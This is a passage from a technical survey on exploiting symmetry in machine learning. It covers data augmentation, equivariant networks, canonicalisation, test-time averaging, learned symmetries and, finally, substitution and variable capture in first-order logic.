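$$\mathrm{Var}\,\bar f(X)=\frac{\sigma^2}{|G|}\big(1+(|G|-1)\rho\big).$$

The variance falls by a factor of $|G|$ only if the versions are uncorrelated on average. With eight versions and a correlation of 0.9, it falls by 9%, which is equivalent to about 10% more data. A faulty tape measure that added the same error to both of the carpenter's readings would make them correlated, and averaging would not remove that error.

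The size of the group can be a poor guide to how much averaging reduces error, even when the noise is independent. Chen and colleagues estimate the mean of a vector with independent Gaussian noise of variance 1 in each coordinate. If the true mean is invariant, averaging one observation over the group gives an expected squared error equal to the number of dimensions that the symmetry leaves free. For ten coordinates, their result gives the following values.

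| Symmetry of the mean | Transformations in the group | Error without averaging | Error with averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip the sign of one coordinate | 2 | 10 | 9 |
| Reverse the order | 2 | 10 | 5 |
| Flip all the signs together | 2 | 10 | 0 |
| Rotate the list of coordinates | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Reorder the coordinates in any way | 3,628,800 | 10 | 1 |

The first three groups each have two members, but one reduces the error only slightly and another eliminates it. Flipping all the signs eliminates the error because zero is the only mean it leaves unchanged, so the symmetry alone determines the answer. The ten rotations of the list reduce the error as much as all 3.6 million reorderings do, because both leave unchanged only vectors whose coordinates are all equal.

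Elesedy and Zaidi find the same dependence on dimension in linear regression, where a model predicts a number from a weighted sum of $d$ inputs. They assume independent Gaussian inputs, correct weights that are invariant under the group, and noise of variance $\sigma^2$ in the labels. They fit the weights by least squares to $n$ examples and then average the fitted model over the group. If $n>d+1$, the averaging lowers the expected test error by

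$$\sigma^2\,\frac{\dim A}{n-d-1},$$

where $\dim A$ is the number of dimensions that the symmetry removes from the space of possible weights. With 20 inputs, 121 examples and $\sigma^2=1$, ordinary least squares has an expected error of 0.20 above the unavoidable noise. If the order of the inputs doesn't matter, the symmetry removes 19 dimensions and averaging eliminates 0.19 of that error. If the only symmetry is that the sign of one input doesn't matter, it eliminates 0.01.

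The gain is largest when the number of examples $n$ is close to the number of input dimensions $d$, where ordinary least squares is so unstable that its expected error is infinite. When $n < d$, averaging helps even if the labels contain no noise, because the data do not fully determine the weights.

An exact figure like this is stronger evidence than an upper bound. Chen and colleagues also prove that averaging the loss cannot raise a model's Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the model can fit random noise, and this can lower a standard upper bound on its error. But Elesedy and Zaidi point out that such results do not establish a real improvement, since ordinary training might already find an invariant model on many common problems. Their own formula applies only to averaging a fitted linear model, not to training on transformed copies.

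Chen and colleagues estimate the effect of augmented training for a small two-layer neural network with quadratic units, trained on Gaussian inputs with $d$ coordinates and far more examples than parameters. Training on all $d$ circular shifts of each input improved the network's statistical efficiency by a factor of about $d/2$, roughly equivalent to having $d/2$ times as many examples.

### Where plain augmentation falls short

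Even when a symmetry is exact, training on transformed copies may not be the best way to use it. In *A Theory of PAC Learnability under Transformation Invariances*, Shao, Montasser and Blum (2022) compare augmentation with the best possible learning algorithm by how many examples each needs to achieve an error rate of at most $\epsilon$ with high probability. An ordinary learner has a fixed class of yes-or-no rules and chooses one that fits the training examples. With augmentation, the rule must also fit all their transformed copies.

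Augmentation can greatly reduce the number of labeled examples needed. Suppose a hypothesis class can label 1,000 inputs in any combination, and the group of label-preserving transformations divides those inputs into two orbits. One labeled example from each orbit, together with its transformed copies, gives all 1,000 labels. An algorithm with no information about the group can only guess the label of each input it has not seen.

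The usual measure of a class's flexibility is its VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that its rules can label in every possible combination. In the worst case, ordinary learning needs a number of examples roughly proportional to this dimension divided by $\epsilon$. For augmentation, Shao and colleagues replace the VC dimension with a count that includes at most one input from each orbit. If a class can freely label $r$ rotated versions of each of $k$ photographs, the count falls from $rk$ to $k$. In this sense a group of $r$ rotations can be worth $r$ times as much data, but this compares worst cases. If only upright photographs occur, ordinary learning also has only $k$ pictures to deal with.

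Shao and colleagues show that augmentation can still be wasteful by constructing a problem in which the copies are useless but the symmetry alone gives the answer. The inputs are the whole numbers from 1 to 200 and their negatives, and the transformation changes a number's sign. Every rule in the class answers "yes" for exactly 100 of the positive numbers and "no" for the other 100 and all the negative numbers. The correct rule is one of these, chosen at random, and the data contain only the 100 positive numbers for which it answers "no".

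Suppose the training set contains 50 of those numbers, all labelled "no". Augmentation adds their negatives, also labelled "no", but every rule in the class already assigns "no" to negative numbers, so the copies do not rule out any of the rules. The algorithm must still pick a rule that assigns "yes" to 100 of the 150 positive numbers outside the training set. Of these 150, 50 occur in the data and should be "no". Nothing in the training set distinguishes them from the other 100, so about 33 of the 50 will get a wrong "yes", for an error rate of about 33%.

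An algorithm that reasons from the symmetry needs no examples. If the answer for 17 were "yes", the answer for −17 would have to be "yes" too, but no rule in the class allows both. So if 17 comes up, its answer must be "no", and the same goes for every other number that can occur. Always answering "no" is therefore correct, but no rule in the class does this, so an algorithm that must pick a rule from the class can't do it either. With $2d$ positive numbers in place of 200, any such algorithm needs a number of examples proportional to $d/\epsilon$, with or without augmentation.

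The best algorithm in this setting has an advantage because it applies the symmetry to the new input as well as to the training examples. Before predicting, it rules out every labelling of the data that would give the new input and its transformed copies different labels. Plain augmentation enforces the symmetry only on the training examples and their transformed copies. However, the construction is a worst case and does not show how inefficient augmentation is on ordinary photographs.

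Augmentation can also do worse than ordinary training, even if every copy has the right label. Shao and colleagues give an example in which land birds are always pictured on land and water birds on water. The transformation swaps the background, which doesn't change the kind of bird. The learner can choose between only two rules, both based solely on the background. When there is water, one rule answers "water bird" and the other answers "land bird". A single original photograph shows which rule is right.

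After augmentation, every training bird appears on both backgrounds with the same label, so each rule is correct for exactly half of the pictures. If the algorithm cannot tell the originals from the copies, it cannot choose between the rules. One bird then provides no information about the next, and the number of examples needed grows with the number of different birds. The upside-down street photographs caused a milder form of the same problem by making the position of the sky useless as a clue. For the birds, marking which pictures are originals solves the problem. Chen and colleagues' theorem does not apply to this case, because land birds on water never occur in the original data.

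### Bounds for strong transformations

Exact invariance is rare in practice, and Bouyahia, LeBlanc and Marchand (2026), in *The Geometry of Invariant Learning*, derive a bound that does not require it. The bound applies to the generalisation gap, which is the difference between a model's average loss on new data and its average loss on the augmented training set. For $n$ examples $Z_i$ with $k$ random transformations $G_j$ of each, and learned parameters $W$, the expected gap is at most

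$$R\left(\sqrt{2D(P\,\|\,P_G)}+\frac1n\sum_{i}\sqrt{2I(Z_i;W)}+\frac{1}{nk}\sum_{i,j}\mathbb{E}\sqrt{2I^{Z_i}(G_j;W)}\right).$$

The constant $R$ depends on how widely the loss varies. The first term measures how much the augmented distribution $P_G$ differs from the original distribution $P$, and is zero if they are the same. In the second term, $I(Z_i;W)$ is the amount of information the parameters contain about a single training example, and it is large if the model has memorised that example. The last term measures how much information the parameters contain about the particular transformations drawn.

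Bouyahia and colleagues relate all three terms to the "group diameter", the largest average distance by which a random transformation moves any input. Strong transformations reduce memorisation by making examples less distinct, but they also move the training data further from the original data and can make the model more sensitive to the particular transformations used in training. Bouyahia and colleagues conclude that moderate strength gives the best balance.

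Their results support the warning about strong transformations better than they support the case for moderate ones. In a worked example, they estimate a Gaussian mean from copies with added random noise. For one-dimensional data with 100 examples, ten copies of each, and noise as large as the data's natural variation, their formula gives these values for the three terms, in units of $R$.

| | No noise | Strong noise |
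|---|---|---|
| Difference between distributions | 0 | 0.44 |
| Information about examples | 0.1003 | 0.1002 |
| Information about transformations | 0 | 0.31 |
| Total | 0.10 | 0.85 |

The noise reduces memorisation, but far too little to offset the other two terms, and the bound is lowest with no augmentation.

Bouyahia and colleagues also trained convolutional networks on MNIST digits and on FashionMNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images, with increasingly large rotations and shifts. The estimated bound rose steadily with the strength of the transformations and closely followed the measured gap. The difference between the distributions accounted for most of the bound, while the two information terms stayed fairly stable.

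The gap is the difference between two losses, so it can rise without the model's predictions getting worse. A model can also have a small gap and still do badly on both training and new data. The gap is an average over the whole dataset, so it can hide large losses in particular categories, like those that random crops caused on ImageNet.

The error that strong transformations can add also depends on the images the model will be used on. If new images are rotated and shifted in the same way as the training images, the first term disappears from the bound. The last term disappears if training uses every transformation in the group for every example. For a finite group $G$ and $k$ random copies of each example, a simpler version of the bound limits the last term to $\sqrt{2\log|G|/k}$, so a larger group requires more copies to keep that term small.

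## Learning a symmetry from data compared with building it into the model

Augmentation encourages a symmetry but does not guarantee it. Practitioners can instead design the network to guarantee the symmetry, convert each input to a standard version before passing it to the network, or average the network's outputs over transformed versions of the input.

### Four ways to obtain an invariance

Most equivariant architectures rely on weight sharing. Convolutional networks share each filter across positions, so when the image shifts, the filter's responses shift with it. Group-equivariant convolutional networks, which Taco Cohen and Max Welling introduced in 2016, extend the sharing to rotations and reflections.

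For quarter turns, the network applies each filter in four orientations. Suppose a 2 × 2 filter adds the two top pixels and subtracts the two bottom ones, so that it responds to patches with a bright top. Turning it clockwise gives versions that respond to a bright right side, a bright bottom and a bright left side. Here are the four responses to a patch, before and after a clockwise quarter turn of the patch:

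$$\begin{pmatrix}5&5\\1&1\end{pmatrix}\to(8,\,0,\,-8,\,0)\qquad\qquad\begin{pmatrix}1&5\\1&5\end{pmatrix}\to(0,\,8,\,0,\,-8)$$

The turn only moves each response one place along the list, which is equivariance. Taking the largest response gives 8 in both cases, which is invariance. The four orientations share four weights, while an ordinary network would have to learn 16. Later layers share weights in a similar way, and the last layer combines all positions and orientations. Sharing weights across variable names can likewise keep renaming from changing a network's output.

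This guarantee holds for any weights, even untrained ones, but only for the chosen group and only if every layer respects it. Quarter turns move pixels exactly onto other pixels, while other angles require interpolation. Lin, Farrahi and Cai (2026) note in *SEIS* that finite grids often weaken the guarantee in practice. In *LieAugmenter*, Santos-Escriche, Lin and Jegelka (2025) trained a network of this kind on handwritten digits turned by up to 90 degrees either way and tested it on digits turned further. It scored 55.6%, compared with 55.2% for an ordinary network. A half turn brings all of those test digits into the training range, so an exactly invariant network should have classified them well. The network was probably not exactly invariant.

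Canonicalisation works with any network. For example, a program can shift a set of points so that their average position is zero, and the network's output then cannot depend on where the set was. In an equivariant task, the program then shifts the output back. It is difficult to find a stable rule for choosing the standard version. Suppose a program turns each picture until its brightest quadrant is at the top left. If two quadrants are almost equally bright, changing one pixel can change how far the program turns the picture, and the network receives a very different input.

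Test-time averaging replaces a trained network $h$ with its orbit average. In an equivariant task, the program also reverses each transformation on the output:

$$\bar h(x)=\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g\in G}g^{-1}h(gx).$$

*Learning Invariances in Neural Networks* (Benton, Finzi and colleagues, 2020) explains that averaging a model's predictions over transformed versions of an input gives an equivariant result if the versions cover the group uniformly. Averaging requires no retraining, but each additional version requires another prediction. Theorem provers can similarly attempt several equivalent versions of a statement.

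Averaging after training can also greatly increase error where augmentation would reduce it. Lawrence and colleagues compare the two in linear regression with more examples than inputs. Suppose the label is the sum of two independent inputs plus noise, so swapping the inputs doesn't change the label. The first input has variance 100 and the second has variance 1. With $n$ examples and noise of variance $\sigma^2$, their formulas give an expected error, beyond the noise itself, of $2\sigma^2/(n-3)$ for ordinary least squares. Training on swapped copies reduces this to $\sigma^2/(n-2)$, but averaging the fitted model over the swap raises it to $25.5\sigma^2/(n-3)$. The second weight is hard to estimate because its input varies little. Averaging adds half of that weight's error to the first weight, which is multiplied by a much larger input.

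| Method | Guarantee | Extra cost | Required knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Augmentation | None for a single model | Often longer training | How to transform inputs and labels |
| Equivariant architecture | Exact for the chosen group if every layer respects it | A specialised network, often slower | The group and how it acts on each layer |
| Canonicalisation | Exact if all versions lead to the same standard one | One conversion per input | A stable rule for the standard version |
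| Test-time averaging | Exact over a whole finite group | One prediction per version | How to transform inputs and reverse the change on outputs |

### Rotations missing from the training data

The advantage of an equivariant architecture is clearest when the training data cover only part of the group. Wang (2026) studied this in *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group*, using small world models, which encode a scene as a vector and predict how an action will change it. Wang trained the models on scenes from a limited range of orientations, such as a 90-degree wedge, then compared their errors on seen and unseen orientations.

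For the equivariant model, this ratio has to be 1. Turning the scene turns the predicted vector and the true vector by the same rotation, which leaves the distance between them unchanged. The measured ratio was 1.00, which mainly confirms that the code was correct. The informative results are those for unconstrained models:

| Model | Error on unseen orientations ÷ error on seen ones |
|---|---|
| Equivariant | 1.00 |
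| Unconstrained, no augmentation, two dimensions | 12.7 |
| Unconstrained, no augmentation, three dimensions | 17.2 |
| Unconstrained, augmentation over the whole group | 1.06–1.46 |

Making the unconstrained model larger also did not make it exactly equivariant when the training data covered only part of the group. On recorded movements of a real robot arm, the ratio was 1.000 for the equivariant model and 11 for an unconstrained model 4.5 times its size.

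An equivariant model's error can be constant across orientations and still be large. In three dimensions, it was about 0.43 on a scale where predicting no change scores 1. The larger unconstrained models fitted the seen orientations at least as well, and full augmentation removed most of their disadvantage on unseen ones. These laptop-scale experiments therefore support building in the symmetry mainly when the training data cannot cover the group, or when small inconsistencies matter.

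### Augmentation at scale

Rotating a molecule on a computer is easy, so augmentation can cover the whole rotation group. Several prominent molecular models now rely on it. AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein structure predictor, had an equivariant architecture, which AlphaFold 3 (2024) replaced with augmentation. Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?*, report that other developers have followed, mainly because augmentation performs similarly with simpler code and less computation. AlphaFold 3 differed from its predecessor in many other ways, so its success shows that a leading system can work without built-in equivariance, but not that removing it improved accuracy.

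In *Does equivariance matter at scale?* (2024), Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues made a more controlled comparison. They simulated 400,000 scenes in which three to ten rigid objects fall and collide, and trained two networks to predict the objects' next positions. One was a standard transformer, and the other had a similar design but was equivariant under rotations, reflections and shifts in space.

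With a small dataset that training repeated thousands of times, the standard transformer did much worse than the equivariant one. Applying new random transformations on each pass closed the gap. When every training example was new, augmentation made no difference, but the equivariant transformer still did better. Brehmer and colleagues fitted the best loss $L$ for a training budget of $C$ arithmetic operations:

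$$L_{\text{standard}}=\frac{1.03}{C^{0.268}},\qquad L_{\text{equivariant}}=\frac{0.14}{C^{0.236}}.$$

Between $10^{16}$ and $10^{19}$ operations, the equivariant model's loss was lower by a factor of about two. This is a substantial advantage, since halving the loss on the first curve takes about 13 times as much computation. But it may not shorten training. Two networks with the same theoretical operation count could differ tenfold in actual training time, and the equivariant software used the hardware less efficiently. The largest budget was only about a millionth of what the largest language models of the time used.

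Augmentation can make up for a shortage of data, but in this experiment it did not match the equivariant network's efficiency when data were plentiful. The experiment covered only one task and two network designs.

*Emergent Equivariance in Deep Ensembles* (2024) proves that training on augmented data makes the average prediction of infinitely many, infinitely wide networks exactly equivariant. *Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation* (2024) shows that the networks do not have to be wide.

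The reason is easiest to see with quarter turns. If we turn all the filters in an ordinary image classifier by 90 degrees and rearrange any other weights tied to image positions to match, the new network gives a turned image the same output that the old one gives the original. If the random starting weights favour no orientation, the two networks are equally likely starting points. If the training set also contains every image in all four orientations, training affects both networks in the same way, so they remain equally likely at the end. Any preference for one orientation therefore cancels out when averaged over all starting points.

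This argument applies to every input, including images unlike the training data. It holds however accurate the networks are, so even the average of infinitely many untrained networks is equivariant. *Equivariant Neural Tangent Kernels* (2024) shows that, for very wide networks, the average prediction of ordinary networks trained with augmentation converges to that of group-convolutional networks.

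A real ensemble is finite, so its average is only approximately equivariant, and each member requires its own training run. In *Equivariance and Augmentation for Bayesian Neural Networks*, Dong, Flinth and Gerken (2026) look for an alternative that takes less computation. A Bayesian neural network learns a probability distribution over its weights in a single training run and averages its predictions over weights drawn from that distribution. Dong et al. prove that a distribution that starts out symmetric stays symmetric throughout training on augmented data if certain conditions hold, mainly that the prior is symmetric and that the chosen family of distributions includes the transformed version of each of its members. The exact average prediction over the learned distribution is then equivariant.

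If the prior is not symmetric, its influence fades as the dataset grows. In practice, the network averages over a finite number $T$ of weight samples, and the bound on the equivariance error contains a term proportional to $1/\sqrt{T}$. Halving that term takes four times as many samples, so some of the computation moves from training to prediction.

None of these results implies that a single augmented network is invariant. Lin, Farrahi and Cai measured how stable a convolutional network's internal features were under small rotations, shifts and changes of scale, on a scale where 1 means complete invariance. Augmentation raised the deepest layer's score from about 0.28 to 0.41.

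### The symmetries a small transformer learns

How well augmentation works also depends on the symmetry and the network. Santos-Escriche and colleagues studied this with a transformer of about 51,000 parameters, with two blocks of one attention head each. The input was an unordered set of points in three-dimensional space. In each block, attention updates every point using a weighted average of information from all the points.

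Santos-Escriche and colleagues built one dataset from five kinds of surface: a sphere, a torus, a double torus, two separate spheres and two linked tori. Stretching or shearing these shapes leaves the label unchanged, so even strong distortions give valid training examples. The other main dataset, ModelNet10, contains 3D models of everyday objects in ten categories, with 1,024 points for each object. The researchers trained the network on different numbers of transformed copies, then measured its accuracy and how much its predicted probabilities changed under new transformations.

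The symmetries fell into a clear order of difficulty:

| Difficulty | Symmetries |
|---|---|
| Easiest | Translation, scaling, and rotation with or without reflection |
| Intermediate | Rotation and translation combined, with or without scaling |
| Hardest | General linear and affine transformations, which can change angles |

The hardest group required many more copies and still gave lower accuracy. All of these transformations preserve the surface labels, so wrong labels cannot explain the difference. The first two groups differed mainly on ModelNet10, where translation and scaling were easiest and rotation required more copies.

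Combinations of transformations are harder to learn than single ones. A function that is exactly invariant to rotation and to translation is also invariant to both together, but a trained network is only approximately invariant, so its errors can accumulate. Combinations also have more dimensions to cover. Translation and rotation have three each, so together they have six, and the same number of random copies covers them more sparsely. Adding attention heads did not noticeably help.

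Santos-Escriche and colleagues also tested transformations larger than any in training, using ModelNet10 objects with coordinates between −1 and 1.

| Transformation | Range in training | Range in the extrapolation test |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 0–90° | 90–180° |
| Translation | 0–1.5 | 1.5–3 |
| Scaling | 1–1.5 times | 1.5–2 times |

The transformer remained approximately invariant beyond its training range. It was compared with two other networks of similar size, DeepSets and PointNet. DeepSets, which processes each point separately before adding up the results, did little better than guessing on the larger translations. PointNet, which has extra modules that can learn to turn an object to a standard orientation, was only slightly more accurate than the transformer on rotations and was slightly less accurate on the larger translations. Translation was the hardest of the three transformations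 for all the networks to extrapolate.

The success with rotations has a plausible explanation in the attention mechanism. Leaving out a constant factor, the attention score between points $x_i$ and $x_j$ is $x_i^\top Bx_j$, where $B$ is a learned matrix. After a rotation $R$, the score becomes

$$(Rx_i)^\top B(Rx_j)=x_i^\top R^\top BR\,x_j.$$

If $B$ is a multiple $\alpha$ of the identity matrix, then $R^\top BR=\alpha R^\top R=B$, so the score does not change. It depends only on the two points' distances from the origin and the angle between them, which rotations and reflections preserve. The condition on $B$ can be weaker, because attention converts each point's scores into weights that add up to 1, and adding the same amount to all of those scores does not change the weights. Only the differences between a point's scores have to stay the same.

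In a transformer trained on 16 rotated copies of each object, the attention weights for new objects barely changed under rotation, as this account predicts. Santos-Escriche and colleagues did not alter the mechanism in a trained network to test whether it causes the invariance, leaving that to future work.

For translation, attention often concentrated on a single landmark point, and the network appeared to subtract the landmark's position from the others. The subtraction relies on residual connections, which add a block's input to its output. Without these connections, a reduced version of the network could not be both accurate and invariant. For scaling, much of the invariance came from normalisation layers, which bring each point's features to a standard size.

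Stable attention weights are also useful for equivariant tasks. If the weights stay the same while the vectors they combine all rotate, the weighted average rotates too. Transformers trained to predict the direction a surface faces at each point showed approximately this pattern.

These findings suggest one reason augmentation has worked well in molecular modelling. Many recent molecular models are transformers, and the symmetries they have to learn are rotations and translations, which suit attention. Augmentation might not work as well for symmetries that fit the architecture less well.

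### Invariance in rare classes

An invariance learned from some classes does not automatically extend to others. Zhou, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?*, tested this on 49 classes of handwritten Japanese characters. They made the class sizes very unequal, ranging from 4,828 training images down to 5. In one version of the dataset, they rotated each image once by a random angle before training. In other versions, they varied the background brightness or stroke thickness.

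For all three types of transformation, the smaller a class was, the more the network's predictions varied under new transformations. Learning to ignore rotation in the large classes, for example, did not fully carry over to the small ones. Training more often on images from the small classes helped somewhat, but it did not add any new angles. The same pattern appeared when every class had the same number of original characters and larger classes differed only in having more transformed versions of them. The variety of transformations within a class therefore mattered more than its number of characters.

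Augmenting every class with the true transformation supplies the missing variety. In the stroke-thickness experiment, where Zhou and colleagues used a loss function designed for classes of unequal size, this raised the average accuracy across classes from 50.4% to 60.4%. When they instead transformed the images with a second network trained to imitate the variation in the data, accuracy reached 56.8%. Such a network is useful for changes that are hard to program, such as weather in photographs of traffic signs, where it raised accuracy from 77.3% to 81.4%. It did not help on iNaturalist, which has 8,142 species.

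An exactly equivariant architecture avoids the problem for the symmetries built into it, because its equivariance does not depend on how many examples a class has.

### Discovering which symmetries hold

All of these methods normally require someone to specify the symmetry. Augerino, a system Benton and colleagues developed, learns how far each kind of transformation can go. For rotation, it draws angles between $-\theta$ and $\theta$ during training and adjusts $\theta$ together with the network's weights. The ordinary training loss doesn't favor wider ranges, so Augerino adds a small reward for them. As long as rotation preserves the labels, widening the range barely raises the loss. Once a 6 starts to turn into a 9, the loss rises sharply and stops the expansion, so the exact size of the reward matters little.

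Benton and colleagues tested Augerino on pictures of two video game characters, where the label depended on both the character and whether it was upright or upside down. Rotations of up to 45 degrees preserved the label, and the limit Augerino learned was within about 11 degrees of that. When the task was to predict the angle of a rotated face, where any rotation changes the label, the learned range shrank to 0.003 radians, or less than a fifth of a degree.

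Augerino chooses ranges for a given list of transformations. LieAugmenter, the system of Santos-Escriche, Lin and Jegelka, learns the transformations themselves. It represents each one as

$$g=\exp\Big(\sum_i w_iL_i\Big),$$

where the matrices $L_i$ are learned directions of change and the $w_i$ are random amounts. One such matrix, for example, generates all rotations in the plane. Training penalises transformations that make the labels harder to predict, as well as trivial ones that barely change the input.

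On digits rotated through the full circle, LieAugmenter reached 99.08% accuracy, compared with 99.06% for augmentation with the true rotations. The harder test used the same split as before, with training rotations of up to 90 degrees and larger ones at test time. LieAugmenter averaged 90.8% and varied considerably between runs, while augmentation with the true rotations scored 99.1%. Discovering the symmetry therefore worked well but did not fully replace knowing it. In predicting one molecular energy, LieAugmenter reduced the average error from 52.7 to 37.1 thousandths of an electronvolt, close to the 36.5 achieved with the true symmetries. It can only find transformations that can be reached gradually from the identity, so it cannot find reflections.

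### Symmetric labels in asymmetric data

Some discovery methods look for transformations that leave the distribution of inputs unchanged. They can miss a valid symmetry when the data favour some orientations, as MNIST and QM9 do. Lawrence and colleagues found that other datasets also favour some orientations. Their classifier distinguished original items from rotated ones with 93.9% accuracy on ModelNet40, a collection of 3D objects in 40 categories, and 89.7% accuracy on QM7b, a collection of small molecules.

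Yet the same methods helped on one dataset and hurt on the other, when tested on items in their original orientations:

| Method | Error in predicting dipoles, QM7b | Accuracy, ModelNet40 |
|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 0.100 | 78.1% |
| Training on rotated copies | 0.052 | 62.0% |
| Averaging over rotations | 0.043 | 61.9% |
| Equivariant network | 0.041 | 60.1% |

*Dipole errors are in atomic units. A molecule's dipole is a vector describing how its electric charge is distributed.*

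This is probably because orientation helps predict the label in ModelNet40 but barely does in QM7b. To test this, Lawrence and colleagues tried to predict the labels from orientation alone. On ModelNet40, accuracy was 12.5%, compared with 8.9% after random rotation. On QM7b, knowing the original orientation improved the dipole predictions by only about 3%. When they realigned the QM7b molecules so that every dipole pointed along the same axis, a network without augmentation did better than an equivariant one.

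The 78.1% score on ModelNet40 depends on objects being in their usual orientation. On randomly rotated objects, the same network scored 16.9%, while the network trained on rotated copies scored 62.4%.

Text can contain similar conventions. To train a language model on crystals, developers have to list each crystal's atoms in some order, although any order describes the same crystal. In one such dataset, Lawrence and colleagues' classifier distinguished original lists from shuffled ones with 95% accuracy. The developers who trained a language model on that dataset had already found that shuffling the lists made the model worse at generating crystals.

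## When a substitution preserves correctness in logic

In formal logic, researchers can usually prove whether a transformation preserves a label, because exact rules determine what every expression means. With photographs and molecules, they often need experiments to find out. But each proof covers only a particular label. For example, replacing a symbol throughout a formula with a longer expression never turns a logical truth into a falsehood, but it can turn an ordinary claim into a logical truth. If the task is to identify logical truths, this substitution gives some training examples the wrong label.

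### Formulas and their labels

A formula is an expression that follows the grammar of a formal language. The simplest such language has letters like $p$ and $q$, which stand for whole statements, and connectives that combine them: $\neg$ (not), $\wedge$ (and), $\vee$ (or) and $\to$ (if … then). First-order logic adds constants such as $a$ and $b$, which name objects, and predicates, which express properties and relations, so $P(a)$ might mean "Alice is tall". It also adds variables and two quantifiers, $\forall x$ (for every $x$) and $\exists x$ (there is an $x$).

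A quantifier binds its variable throughout the part of the formula that it governs. An occurrence of a variable is free if no quantifier binds it. In $P(x)\wedge\forall x\,Q(x)$, the $x$ after $P$ is free and the $x$ after $Q$ is bound. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Classical Logic* (2000) explains that free variables are placeholders, while bound variables express generality.

An interpretation gives the symbols meaning by specifying a domain of objects, an object for each constant, and which objects each predicate applies to. For example, $\forall x\,\exists y\,R(y,x)$ is true if the domain is the natural numbers and $R$ means "is greater than". It is false if the domain contains only the numbers from 1 to 10, because none of them is greater than 10.

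A formula is valid if it is true in every interpretation, satisfiable if it is true in at least one, and unsatisfiable if it is true in none. For example, $p\vee\neg p$ is valid, $p\vee q$ is satisfiable but not valid, and $p\wedge\neg p$ is unsatisfiable. A valid formula with free variables must also be true whichever objects those variables stand for.

Premises entail a conclusion if no interpretation makes all the premises true and the conclusion false. For example, "Every cat is an animal" and "Tom is a cat" entail "Tom is an animal". A finite list of premises entails a conclusion exactly when the single formula "if all the premises, then the conclusion" is valid.

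### Bound variables and capture

The name of a bound variable does not affect a formula's meaning. For example, $\forall x\,P(x)$ and $\forall y\,P(y)$ both mean that everything has the property $P$. Expressions that differ only in the names of their bound variables are alpha-equivalent. In a 1939 course at Notre Dame, later published as *Logic Lectures* (2017), Kurt Gödel told students that the notation for bound variables is arbitrary, but that anyone making a substitution has to be careful about which letters are used for them.

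The following formula shows why. It means that for every $x$ there is a $y$ greater than $x$, which is true of the natural numbers:

$$\forall x\,\exists y\;(y>x).$$

Renaming $y$ to $z$ in $\forall x\,\exists y\,(y>x)$ gives $\forall x\,\exists z\,(z>x)$, which means the same thing. Renaming $y$ to $x$ gives $\forall x\,\exists x\,(x>x)$. The inner quantifier now binds both sides of the inequality, so the formula means that some number is greater than itself, which is false. This error is called variable capture, and it happens when a substitution puts a variable under a quantifier that did not bind it before.

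Capture can also happen when an expression replaces a free variable. The formula $\exists y\,(y>x)$ is true for every natural number $x$, so it should stay true when $y+1$ replaces $x$. But replacing $x$ directly gives $\exists y\,(y>y+1)$, which is false. Capture-avoiding substitution first renames the bound variable, giving $\exists z\,(z>x)$, and then replaces $x$ to give $\exists z\,(z>y+1)$, which is true. *Theorem Proving and Algebra* (2021) proves that a valid first-order formula stays valid under any substitution that avoids capture.

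The Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn found that all this renaming took a lot of computer time and programming effort, and proposed getting rid of the names. De Bruijn (1972), in *Lambda Calculus Notation with Nameless Dummies, a Tool for Automatic Formula Manipulation*, replaces each bound variable with a number. To find the number, one starts at the variable and counts the binders on the way outwards, up to and including the variable's own. He worked in the lambda calculus, a notation for functions, but pointed out that the method applies to other binders too. With quantifiers, it gives

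$$\forall x\,\exists y\,(y>x)\;\longrightarrow\;\forall\,\exists\,(1>2),\qquad\qquad \forall x\,\exists x\,(x>x)\;\longrightarrow\;\forall\,\exists\,(1>1).$$

Any correct renaming of the first formula also produces $\forall\,\exists\,(1>2)$, while the incorrect renaming produces a different result. Using these numbers, now known as de Bruijn indices, is therefore a form of canonicalisation. Near ties cannot arise here, as they can with the rule that turns a picture until its brightest quadrant is at the top left.

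The notation has drawbacks. The same variable can have different numbers in different places. For example, $\forall x\,(P(x)\wedge\exists y\,R(x,y))$ becomes $\forall\,(P(1)\wedge\exists\,R(2,1))$, where $x$ is first 1 and then 2. Free variables take their numbers from an agreed list, as if the list were extra binders outside the formula. When a substitution moves an expression under another binder, the program has to add 1 to every number in it that refers to a free variable. De Bruijn did not recommend the system for human readers, and suggested that computers translate into it on input and out of it on output. The notation also leaves the names of constants and predicates alone, so $P(a)$ and $P(b)$ remain different formulas.

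### Why the label matters

Constants, predicates and statement letters usually have no fixed meaning in a logic problem, so a program can rename them too. For example, swapping $p$ and $q$ turns $p\wedge\neg q$ into $q\wedge\neg p$. The first formula is true when $p$ is true and $q$ is false, and the second is true when those values are swapped. Every interpretation of one formula has a matching interpretation that gives the other the same truth value. A one-to-one renaming of uninterpreted symbols therefore preserves whether a formula is valid or satisfiable and whether premises entail a conclusion.

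If the task is to find values that satisfy the formula, the answer needs the same renaming, just as a Sudoku solution has to be rotated along with its board.

A sign flip replaces $p$ with $\neg p$ everywhere. Each interpretation is again paired with another, this time the one that reverses the truth value of $p$. If we cancel double negations, the renamings and sign flips of $n$ letters form a group with $2^n\,n!$ members, or about 3.7 billion for ten letters. Flipping only some occurrences of a letter can turn a valid formula such as $p\vee\neg p$ into $p\vee p$, which is not valid.

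Uniform substitution replaces every occurrence of a symbol with the same expression, which can be of any complexity. This can make a formula valid or unsatisfiable when the original was neither. For example, replacing $q$ with $\neg p$ turns $p\vee q$ into $p\vee\neg p$, which is valid, and $p\wedge q$ into $p\wedge\neg p$, which is unsatisfiable.

A truth table explains the asymmetry. The letters $p$ and $q$ have four combinations of truth values, and $p\vee q$ is false only when both are false. After the substitution, the two parts always have opposite values, so only two of the four combinations can occur, and the formula is true in both. In general, every case of the new formula corresponds to a case of the old one, but some old cases may have no counterpart. A formula that was always true or always false therefore stays that way. A formula that was true in some cases and false in others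 may become always true, become always false, or stay mixed.

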